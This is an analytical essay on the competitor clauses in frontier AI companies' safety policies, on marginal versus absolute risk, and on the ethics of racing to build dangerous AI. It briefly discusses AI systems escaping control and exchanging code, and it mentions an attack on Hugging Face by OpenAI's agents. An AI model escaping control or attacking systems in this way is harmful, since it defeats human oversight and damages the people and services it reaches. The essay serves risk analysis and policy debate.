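OpenAI avoids this problem when it rates capabilities, because it compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can change the safeguards required for a model rated High in biological capability, but not the rating itself. Anthropic similarly suggests the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. xAI's August 2025 policy also set a limit that does not depend on competitors, under which its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests they are meant to refuse on subjects such as biological weapons.

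The table compares the explicit clauses.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence | Change in duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2024** | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Not specified | May lower its safeguards | Must admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| **Anthropic, 2026: in the lead** | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Clear | Must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained | Ends when the lead does |
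| **Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals** | All close rivals have strong protections | Strong | Must match them, delaying if necessary | Covers only highly capable models |
| **Anthropic, 2026: better safeguard** | One rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Strong | Must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |
| **OpenAI, 2025** | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May adjust its safeguards in that area | Must not meaningfully raise overall risk, must stay above the rival and must tell the public |
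| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Not specified | May not adopt its own | Not specified |

### Can two firms release each other?

Two firms with loosening clauses can release each other from their commitments if the clauses set no minimum for safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and firms A and B have each promised 10 unless the other falls short. A wrongly believes that B has dropped to 6, so A drops to 6. B confirms that A has dropped and drops to 6 too. Each can now truthfully cite the other's weak safeguards to justify its own, although A's original belief was false.

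OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival prevents this if both firms adopt it, because they cannot each be more protective than the other. But there is no single agreed way to score safeguards. Suppose A now has filters of strength 8 and monitoring of strength 4, while B has the reverse. If A thinks filters deserve three quarters of the weight and B thinks monitoring does, each gives itself 7 and the other 5. Both can then claim in good faith to be the more protective firm, though both have fallen well below 10.

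A third firm makes it even easier for A and B to weaken their safeguards. If C has no clause and safeguards of strength 2, A and B can each drop to 3 and stay above C. Neither has to compare its safeguards with the other's, because OpenAI's condition mentions only the developer whose conduct triggered the clause. One careless firm could therefore lead every firm with such a clause to lower its standards. The requirement not to raise overall risk might prevent this, but A can argue that it adds little to the danger from C, and B can argue that it adds little to the danger from A and C. Whether those arguments succeed depends on how the firms measure marginal risk.

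Tightening clauses have a corresponding weakness. If developer A must delay only when developer B is demonstrably careful, and B only when A is, neither has to delay until the other has shown that it is careful. Anthropic says it intends to invest in clear demonstrations of its own safety, which would help a rival that had a similar clause, but none of the other explicit clauses in the table is a tightening clause.

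### Who decides that the trigger is met?

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether these clauses apply. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information and says it will use its best judgement. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A company that wants to go ahead has a reason to judge its rivals careless when that would loosen its own commitments, and to judge the evidence of their care inadequate when accepting it would tighten them.

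If rigorously confirming a rival's conduct meant being 95% certain, OpenAI would need four independent warning signs like those in the earlier example, or one much more reliable test. In that example, two signs made it 80% likely that a rival was cheating. A third would raise this to 94% and a fourth to over 98%.

Evidence about what rivals are training is even harder to get. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a credible slowdown would require several leading companies, in more than one country, to be able to check on each other. If that is right, Anthropic would rarely have the clear evidence about rivals, at least foreign ones, that two of its own scenarios require.

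Outside review of Anthropic's decisions is limited. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally if the report covers a highly capable model and the published version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. But reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and they have 30 days to comment, so they could publish their criticism after the company has decided.

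Embedded evaluators would be better judges of whether a trigger has been met. If they certified that a company's protections met a shared standard, a careful company could prove this to its rivals without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough.

### Tightening or loosening?

The two kinds of clause could produce the same behaviour if each developer knew whether its rival was careful. A developer that is strict unless its rival is careless would then act just like one that is relaxed unless its rival is careful. When a developer can't tell, the first kind of clause keeps it strict and the second lets it relax.

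As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rival has an 80% chance of being careful, and there is a 50% chance of proving whether it is.

| | Chance that the developer must be strict |
|---|---|
| **Loosening clause, strict by default** | 90% |
| **Tightening clause, relaxed by default** | 40% |

The loosening clause releases the developer only when someone can prove the rival is careless, which happens 10% of the time, so the developer stays bound the other 90%. The tightening clause binds it only 40% of the time, when someone can prove the rival is careful. By this comparison, Anthropic's change of default was a much larger concession than it appears in the three scenarios.

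But a strict default is less useful if the company will abandon it under pressure. If the developer always kept the duties of its tightening clause, the loosening clause would produce more safety only if the developer kept its strict duty more than about 44% of the time (40 divided by 90). Anthropic's rewrite is some evidence that a company may not keep such a duty for long once it begins to seem burdensome. A tightening clause is easier to keep because it applies mainly when delay harms the developer least, either because no rival is close or because the close rivals are careful too.

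Tightening clauses also give rivals a better reason to be open, because a rival that wants its competitor to be careful has to show that it is careful itself. With a loosening clause, a careless rival can keep its competitor bound by hiding its conduct. Tightening clauses should help most among companies already inclined to be cautious, since a company that intends to race has no careful conduct to show.

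Whether a company should adopt a tightening clause therefore depends on what it would do without one. If it would promise nothing, the clause can only add to safety. If it would keep an unconditional promise, replacing that promise with the clause gives up most of the protection.

### The case for competitor clauses

The simplest argument for competitor clauses is that they are honest. Companies watch their rivals whether or not their policies mention it. A company that expects to respond to them should say so before anyone relies on its promise, so that employees, customers and governments can object to the terms. Anthropic makes a similar argument, saying it preferred "more realistic unilateral commitments" to redefining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them.

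A clause can also make a promise easier to keep. A company with an absolute rule may have to choose between a very damaging pause and openly breaking the rule, which would make its other promises look doubtful too. With a clause, it can respond to a reckless rival while keeping its remaining duties, such as OpenAI's duty to tell the public. That announcement might also help by warning governments that a dangerous model was on the market without proper safeguards.

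Loosening clauses may also deter carelessness. Suppose that, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the committed developer announces that it will pause as long as the rival does and race otherwise. Suppose also that it can respond before the rival gains anything. The rival can no longer race alone. Its payoff is 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, so it pauses.

The same threat is less believable in chicken, because if the rival races anyway, the committed developer gets 0 by carrying out the threat and 1 by backing down. In either game, if the rival is certain to race, the clause does not deter it and both developers race.

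### The case against them

The main objection to loosening clauses is that they weaken a developer's commitments when the risk is greatest. The clause leaves the developer's duties intact while the rest of the industry is careful, but a careful developer poses little danger in those conditions. When a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the total risk rises and the clause lets the developer do less to reduce its own share. Anthropic's tightening clauses have a similar gap, since its extra duties disappear when a close rival is careless.

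A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when competitors do can also help bring about the situation it was written for. Anthropic fears that the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and they will do so more easily if other companies' policies let those companies follow. A company that wants to go ahead would also have a ready excuse in its own policy, as the Soviet Union had in France's nuclear tests.

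Defenders of clauses tied to competitors' behavior can answer that a company looking for an excuse will find one anyway, as the unilateral rewriting of several policies suggests. But rewriting a policy attracts attention and criticism, while a company that invokes an existing clause can claim to be keeping its word.

This objection would be much weaker if every clause had a floor, meaning safeguards that a company keeps no matter what its competitors do. Anthropic has a floor for models that could help novices make known biological and chemical weapons, because it promises to maintain or improve its current protections regardless of what other companies do. For models that could automate AI research, its unconditional promises are mostly to do safety work and publish the results, with no minimum level of safety that the work must reach. OpenAI's floor depends partly on its rival's safeguards,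 so a more careless rival would lower it.

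## Marginal risk and the claim that someone else would build it anyway

A developer that drops its safeguards because a rival has none can say that the danger already exists. This claim is only about marginal risk, which is the risk the developer adds to what would exist anyway. Absolute risk is the total risk from the developer's own systems. A non-compliant rival can reduce a committed developer's marginal risk to zero without changing its absolute risk.

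Suppose that a model without safeguards could help people make a biological weapon. If it were the only such model, there would be a 10% chance that somebody used it in a catastrophic attack. A rival releases one, and a committed developer has just finished its equal. (These numbers are invented, as are the others below that name no source.)

| | Total risk if the committed developer holds back | Total risk if it releases without safeguards | Its marginal risk |
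|---|---|---|---|
| **No rival model** | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| **Rival's equal model already public** | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The second row assumes that everyone who would attack with the committed developer's model would otherwise use the rival's. The developer's absolute risk is 10% in both rows because its model is equally useful to an attacker in each.

### Why judge by marginal risk?

Marginal risk is the change in risk that a decision causes. In the second row, filters would make the model less useful to honest biologists without preventing any attacks. The money spent on filters might do more good elsewhere, for instance in screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes this reasoning as intuitive but goes on to criticise it.

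Marginal risk is also easier to measure. To estimate absolute risk, a company has to know how many people want to commit mass murder and how often they would succeed, and catastrophes are too rare to provide that data. To begin estimating marginal risk, it can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do on harmless parts of the work an attack would require.

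*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says marginal risk is usually the better measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as a system that escapes control. The increase in risk should still be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

These are reasons to compare a model with some baseline, but not necessarily with a rival's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a "pre-AI" baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. Williams and colleagues say it is unusual for companies to measure themselves against competitors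 in this way. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### When the baseline is wrong

The zero in the table depends on three judgements: that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that copying those safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies will often get these wrong. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them, even though it knew far more about that model than about anyone else's. A rival may also exaggerate its results or keep its safeguards secret.

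If the committed developer is 90% sure of each judgement, and the three are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one is wrong. If any mistake means the release adds the full 10 points, its expected marginal risk is 2.7 points instead of zero. A developer that wants to release the model may also be overconfident.

The rival's model may come later than the committed developer's. Suppose the 10% risk builds up evenly over a year, and the rival has announced its model but not released it. If the committed developer releases six months before the rival, it adds about 5 percentage points of risk, and defenders lose six months to prepare. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a company should count models it merely expects from competitors. If companies did count them, each might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Two developers could then correctly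 predict each other's releases and release models that neither would have released alone.

A rival that runs its model on its own servers can also withdraw it or add filters later. The committed developer's unchanged model would then account for the whole 10 points. An open-weight model provides a more stable baseline, but a developer that responds by publishing its own weights can't withdraw them if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

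Once both models are public, each developer can cite the other's model as a reason not to withdraw its own. Withdrawing either model alone would not reduce the risk, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together create the entire 10%.

### Harms that grow with every model

Even if the two models are equal, the second may add to the danger. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for it to add no misuse risk: attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable, and they think the third is unlikely because one model may be strong where the other is weak. Some would-be attackers will use whichever chatbot they already have.

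The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. If a chatbot sometimes encourages users' suicidal thoughts, a second one with the same fault will reach people who never used the first. The risk of losing control grows with every system that might escape. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour.

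The excuse is therefore strongest for a model like the one in the example, where the main danger is that it could give attackers information they need to obtain only once, and weakest for a system that might itself escape control.

In *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger compares developers to laboratories that experiment on dangerous pathogens. He argues that if a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, learning that another laboratory is equally careless doesn't make this acceptable. But marginal reasoning, properly applied, gives the same answer. Each laboratory could start a pandemic on its own, so the first still adds about 1 percentage point to the monthly risk.

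### How small additions build up

Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 2 points of risk, and each developer's policy allows an increase of up to 3. All ten assess their models correctly and follow their policies, but together they add 20 points. Their separate limits would allow up to 30, because nobody has set a limit on the total.

A single developer can do the same thing over time. A model that added 12 points would fail the test, but the developer could reach the same capability in four releases that add 3 points each. Krueger notes that one response would be to limit the rate of increase, though he has not seen anyone propose it.

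Risk can grow even faster if the tolerated increase is a percentage of the existing risk. If each release may raise risk by 10%, 24 releases can raise it almost tenfold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and that judging each open-weight release against the last would be a "slippery slope".

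Simple addition overstates the total risk, as Krueger acknowledges, because two systems can't each destroy humanity. Ten independent 2% risks combine to about 18%, not 20%. The total is even lower if the developers use similar technology, because their systems would then tend to be safe or unsafe together.

But this overlap also makes each developer's own contribution look smaller. A commenter on Krueger's post imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building superintelligence. The first system built determines the outcome for everyone, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The risk of doom is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than 3 points. Since any of them can call itself the third, all three would pass the 3-point test even though doom is very likely.

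Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as unsolved, partly because developers measure increases in risk from different baselines, so nobody can simply add them up.

### The downward ratchet

One principle of European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues warn that if AI developers instead compare themselves with their most careless rival, the least responsible company will set the standard for the industry.

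Standards fall more easily than they recover. Suppose that five developers block 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests, and that each is willing to lower its safeguards to match the weakest. Soon all five block only 60%. If the developer that started at 60% then improves to 90%, the other four don't have to follow, because each can point to three others that still block only 60%. A lapse of a few months at one company could therefore lower everyone's standards for years.

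### Fixed baselines, caps and staying safer

A defender of marginal risk can accept these objections and ask for better rules. One such rule could use a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses to rate capabilities. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts such "static historical standards" with marginal risk. A rival's release does not move a fixed baseline, but ten developers that each add 2 points still add 20 in total.

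A cap on total risk would prevent this. Under a cap of 6 points, ten developers could add 0.6 each, or three could add 2 each and the other seven nothing. Somebody has to divide the allowance and turn away developers who arrive after it is used up, which probably requires a government.

A cap is hard on careful developers when a rival ignores it. In the weapon example, the rival alone has created 10 points, so other developers may not add any, and the total still exceeds the cap. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* more modestly recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

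A developer can also promise to stay safer than its rival, as OpenAI does in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). This stops it from adding as much risk as the rival, but does not limit the total risk from all developers. If a rival adds 10 points of risk and nine developers respond by adding 2 each, all nine are much safer than the rival, but the total rises from 10 to 28. OpenAI also rules out any meaningful increase in overall risk, so whether it could add 2 points depends largely on whether it would consider them meaningful.

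Marginal risk is still a sensible way to choose which safeguard to fund next, but it is a poor test of whether a risk is acceptable, because each developer treats the others' conduct as fixed.

Courts sometimes reject this kind of excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable. A company that removes safeguards because a rival has none may find it especially hard to defend itself, because installing them showed that it had foreseen the harm.

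### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral version of this excuse in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but reasons that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover remarks that people could defend almost any wrong this way, because there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer.

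He distinguishes the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. The first often seems true only because the act's effect is compared with a much larger problem. Saving one life in a famine matters a great deal, even though the famine goes on. Likewise, 2 percentage points of risk look small next to 20, but a 2% chance of an attack that would kill a million people means 20,000 expected deaths.

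Glover's best-known example concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), although the villagers are as hungry as before.

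Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm. By the same principle, each of the ten developers is responsible for its 2 points even though it stayed below its own limit.

Derek Parfit discussed the problem in 1984. In his version, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. He also considered harms that no single person could have prevented, as when two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit replied that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

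The two unsafeguarded models in the weapon example form such a set. If the developers are still deciding, Parfit's principle implies that both should hold back. It is less clear how the principle applies to a developer whose rival has already published its weights, because holding back can no longer protect anyone.

### When replaceability excuses an act

Glover thinks an act is not wrong if someone else really would do the same thing with the same results and refusing would have no other good effects.

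He rejects the test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same, because a full description of the scientist's choice includes the fact that someone equally qualified is ready to step in. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the results would be no worse.

But Glover finds that the excuse often fails once all the consequences are counted:

- The scientist could do something more useful instead.
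- If colleagues respect him, his acceptance makes the work more respectable, while a refusal on principle slightly discredits it.
- If he takes the job and secretly works slowly to limit the damage, he has to keep lying, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.
- His choice may feed a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A developer that abandons a pause may similarly destroy the others' confidence that it will last.

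The excuse that someone else would build it anyway works best for an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of finding other work. Glover contrasts him with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could matter a great deal because people would notice. A leading AI company is much more like Russell, since people would notice its refusal too.

An AI company also differs from the scientist in that building a dangerous model does not stop a rival from doing the same. The laboratory has one vacancy, so an applicant who takes it keeps somebody else out, whereas the company's rival can still build a second dangerous model. The company may therefore be wrong that its own model makes no difference, even if it is right that someone else will build one. The replaceability argument fits employees better, although a company may struggle to replace an exceptional researcher.

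The excuse works only in part if a substitute is probable but not certain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model at the same time. A developer that releases the weapon model then adds an average of 2 points, a fifth of the full 10. Pausing for a while may show the developer whether the others would carry on. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes such a pause, after which the developer resumes training if the others have not paused.

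Leaving a pause that others are keeping may also be unfair. Glover thinks a voter who stays at home does not treat other voters unfairly, because voting becomes no harder for them. But someone who stops pushing a car makes everyone else push harder. A developer that leaves a pause is more like the person who stops pushing, because its progress makes the pause harder on those who stay. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, points out that people who care about fairness may object even when nobody bears an extra burden.

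### The duty not to build it

Some people think it hardly matters whether someone else would build it anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and need an extremely good reason not to. One of his headings calls building such a thing "deontologically evil". Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results than the alternatives. He does not consider himself a deontologist but thinks the description fits.

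On this view, a rival's recklessness does not make it permissible for a company to be reckless too. The people whose lives are at stake have not agreed to the risk, and a company owes them no less because another company is also wronging them. Krueger similarly allows that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it from someone putting everyone's lives at risk.

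Glover discusses an older statement of this attitude, from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which said that a brave person refuses to take part in lies even if lies come to rule the world. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers will free nineteen of their twenty captives if a passing traveller shoots the other one. If the traveller refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty, including the one he would have shot. Glover would admire a man who could not bring himself to fire, but still thinks refusing is the wrong decision.

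The traveller's case supports building the dangerous system only if doing so saves people whom the developer's rival would otherwise have harmed. If it only adds a second danger, the developer is like a traveller who shoots a captive without saving anyone.

In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander looks for a rule that would decide such cases. He reasons that nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even if they are sure it would do good, because far more people feel sure than are right. But doing what everyone should do can be disastrous if nobody else does it. For example, Ukraine should not disband its army, even though the world would be better without armies.

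The best rule he can find forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm against them has broken down so badly that people who follow it lose out to people who don't. He thinks this rule permits supporting the most responsible AI company, because so many companies are already racing. He admits that it would also permit someone to work as a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the usual guards, and he does not solve this problem.

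*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that such a duty binds only people who believe their work is likely to cause great harm. Someone who honestly thought a system was safe would not break the duty by building it. One commenter objects that rules are supposed to coordinate people who disagree, which is difficult if each person's beliefs decide whether a rule applies to them. The exemption would not help most committed developers, who made their promises because they thought such systems could be catastrophic.

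Alexander has since given the consequentialist answer more directly, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He does not think the better side should surrender if attempts at a joint pause fail. He likewise votes for the less bad political party, would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army, and does not think a country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

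Pace replies with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace suggests that the government should arrest the citizens too. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. Pace suggests that an employee should quit and condemn the company.

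Whether Pace's or Alexander's analogies fit better depends partly on whether superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, is dangerous as soon as somebody builds it. If it is, the careful company threatens the same people as the careless one, as in Pace's examples. Alexander's examples fit better if a careful company could build it with much less danger and then protect people from the others.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this second possibility is too easy to believe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he finds the same reasoning in Alexander's careful argument and in a nationalist American one: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Every racing developer can reason this way, and most must be wrong to think they are the safest. A developer's belief that it is the safest is therefore weak evidence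 that it should race.

Alexander also thinks a careful developer can do good by staying in the race. This is a stronger claim than that someone else would build AGI anyway, which would show at most that joining the race does no harm. The commenter on Krueger's post believes that people work on AGI because they think they can do good, not because the marginal risk is low. To support the stronger claim, a developer has to show that its own work lowers the total risk, and a rival's bad conduct alone is not evidence of that.

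## The argument that a cautious developer may continue

A developer that keeps training while others race can argue that a catastrophe is less likely with it in the race than without it. The argument has five premises:

1. Others will build dangerous AI whatever this developer does.
2. This developer would build it more safely, by enough to matter.
3. Staying at the frontier gives the developer safety knowledge and influence that it could not get otherwise.
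4. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel these gains.
5. It will slow down when the time comes to spend its lead.

The premises can partly make up for one another. A developer far safer than its rivals could justify continuing even without influence over them, and one with a great deal of influence might need only a small safety advantage.

Amodei defends Anthropic with much of this argument in his November essay. When he entered the field, he thought the chance of disaster depended on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, while some people thought the chance was fixed. He helped found Anthropic hoping its existence would lower the total risk. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

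### "Against SURA"

The argument became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's models possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He rejects two reasons that the companies give for racing: that China must not be the first to build AI that improves itself, and that each American company must beat the rest because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks neither China nor the United States, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. He doesn't condemn people who stay at the companies, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders do.

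Three weeks later, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised a broader position. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and Scott Alexander uses it for the view that this is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway. He attributes three demands to its supporters:

- Companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect others to keep racing.
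- Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors.
- A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects a rival such as China to continue.

Bengio's call resembles the demand on employees, but he offers them something to do next. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to design AI that is safe from the start, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Irving calls Alexander's version of a unilateral pause a strawman and defends a limited one.

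Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. If that fails, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that does not share their concern. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and release a superintelligence at the last possible moment before that company caught up. Waiting that long would let them do the research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one without a global pause.

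His fallback works only if careful companies are ahead when it is needed, so he objects to demands that they stop now. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and the technology to verify a treaty, while the fallback needs companies with good alignment teams and a large lead that they will actually use.

Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should work for a global pause and prepare in case it fails, and he considers the need for a fallback Alexander's best point. But he doubts that every person or group must do both. He also expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable calls for companies to stop would help even the fallback.

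### Whether others would build it anyway

Several companies can build frontier models, and the leading American ones are only a few months apart. If one of them stops, another will probably reach the same capability soon. Even governments might not be able to stop everyone for long. Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that governments can control access to computing power more easily than research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the controls can produce more capable systems.

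Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, does not think restraint is hopeless. Frontier AI depends on chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage, and he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

The argument that others will go ahead is flawed because every company is one of the "others" to its rivals. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained in September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. If all the companies would be willing to stop together, the prediction that somebody will build dangerous AI comes true only because each company acts on it. In his October letter, Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control.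 By his account, the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

Some rivals, such as a company that thinks the danger is small or a government that wants a military advantage, would carry on even if the committed developer paused. But this supports continuing only if those rivals are also more careless than the developer, because beating an equally careful rival does nothing for safety.

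A developer that cites the race to justify continuing also has a reason to try to end the race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. He is confident, though, that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". A company that cites the race in its defence but uses its political influence for other things does not meet this standard.

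### How much safer the careful developer is

Amodei explains how a developer's choices could change the risk. Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, says the company's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

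A better safety record may partly reflect luck. Joe Benton says this about Anthropic in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Suppose two equally careless companies each have a 30% chance of a severe incident in a given year. (This number is invented, as are those below without a source.) There is a 21% chance that the first has none and the second has at least one, so a one-year difference is weak evidence that the first is safer.

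It is also unclear whether care with today's models will be enough for superintelligence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim whoever builds superintelligence if they are well beyond those methods. The table shows how a careful developer's advantage depends on how difficult the problems are.

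| How hard safety turns out to be | Probability | Careful developer's risk | Careless developer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| **Difficult but solvable with care** | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| **Beyond anyone's methods** | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| **Overall** | | 10% | 30% |

Care makes a difference only in the middle row. If the chance that safety is beyond anyone's methods rose from 5% to 25%, and the chance that it is easy fell to 25%, the overall risk would be 30% for the careful developer and 50% for its rival. The careful developer's risk would still be 20 percentage points lower than its rival's, but three times as high as before.

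Defenders can reply that a 20-point difference is worth having even when both risks are terrible. That is true if the careful developer's system replaces the careless one's. If both companies finish their systems, the careful company has to protect the world from the careless one's system. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. According to CA23, Anthropic is in effect gambling on a "pivotal act", a decisive use of powerful AI that would keep the world safe from then on. A good filter for biological questions is little evidence that a company could carry out such an act, or that anyone should trust it to.

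### What a developer gains by staying at the frontier

Only a company with a very capable model can study how that model behaves during training. Amodei adds that competitors can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that its detailed risk analyses help the public supervise the industry. Anthropic's commercial success also gives it influence over policy. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate and critic of the company, Amodei said that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, when regulation was very unpopular.

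A company can also use that influence for its own benefit. Calvin's complaints, which Mowshowitz summarises, include a draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin thinks it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Bengio similarly complains that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

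Some of the knowledge may be available without building the next model. A developer that pauses can keep studying its strongest model, although its rivals will eventually have stronger ones. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees can study models they did not build, and Benton left Anthropic to join METR, which does this work. But evaluators can't test a new way of training a frontier model unless somebody trains one. The premise is therefore more plausible for knowledge of training methods than of how finished models behave.

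It is less clear that a developer has to be first. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also lists this comment, and Amodei again thinks the company could have handled it better. In his reply, Amodei maintains that the "race to the top" is far more effective when the company practising it is at the frontier, but a footnote to his November essay says it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If a close second place brings most of the influence, a developer needs some other reason to try to be first.

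### How much its presence speeds up the race

Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall. In his reply to Calvin, he lists decisions that cost the company money, including strong biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

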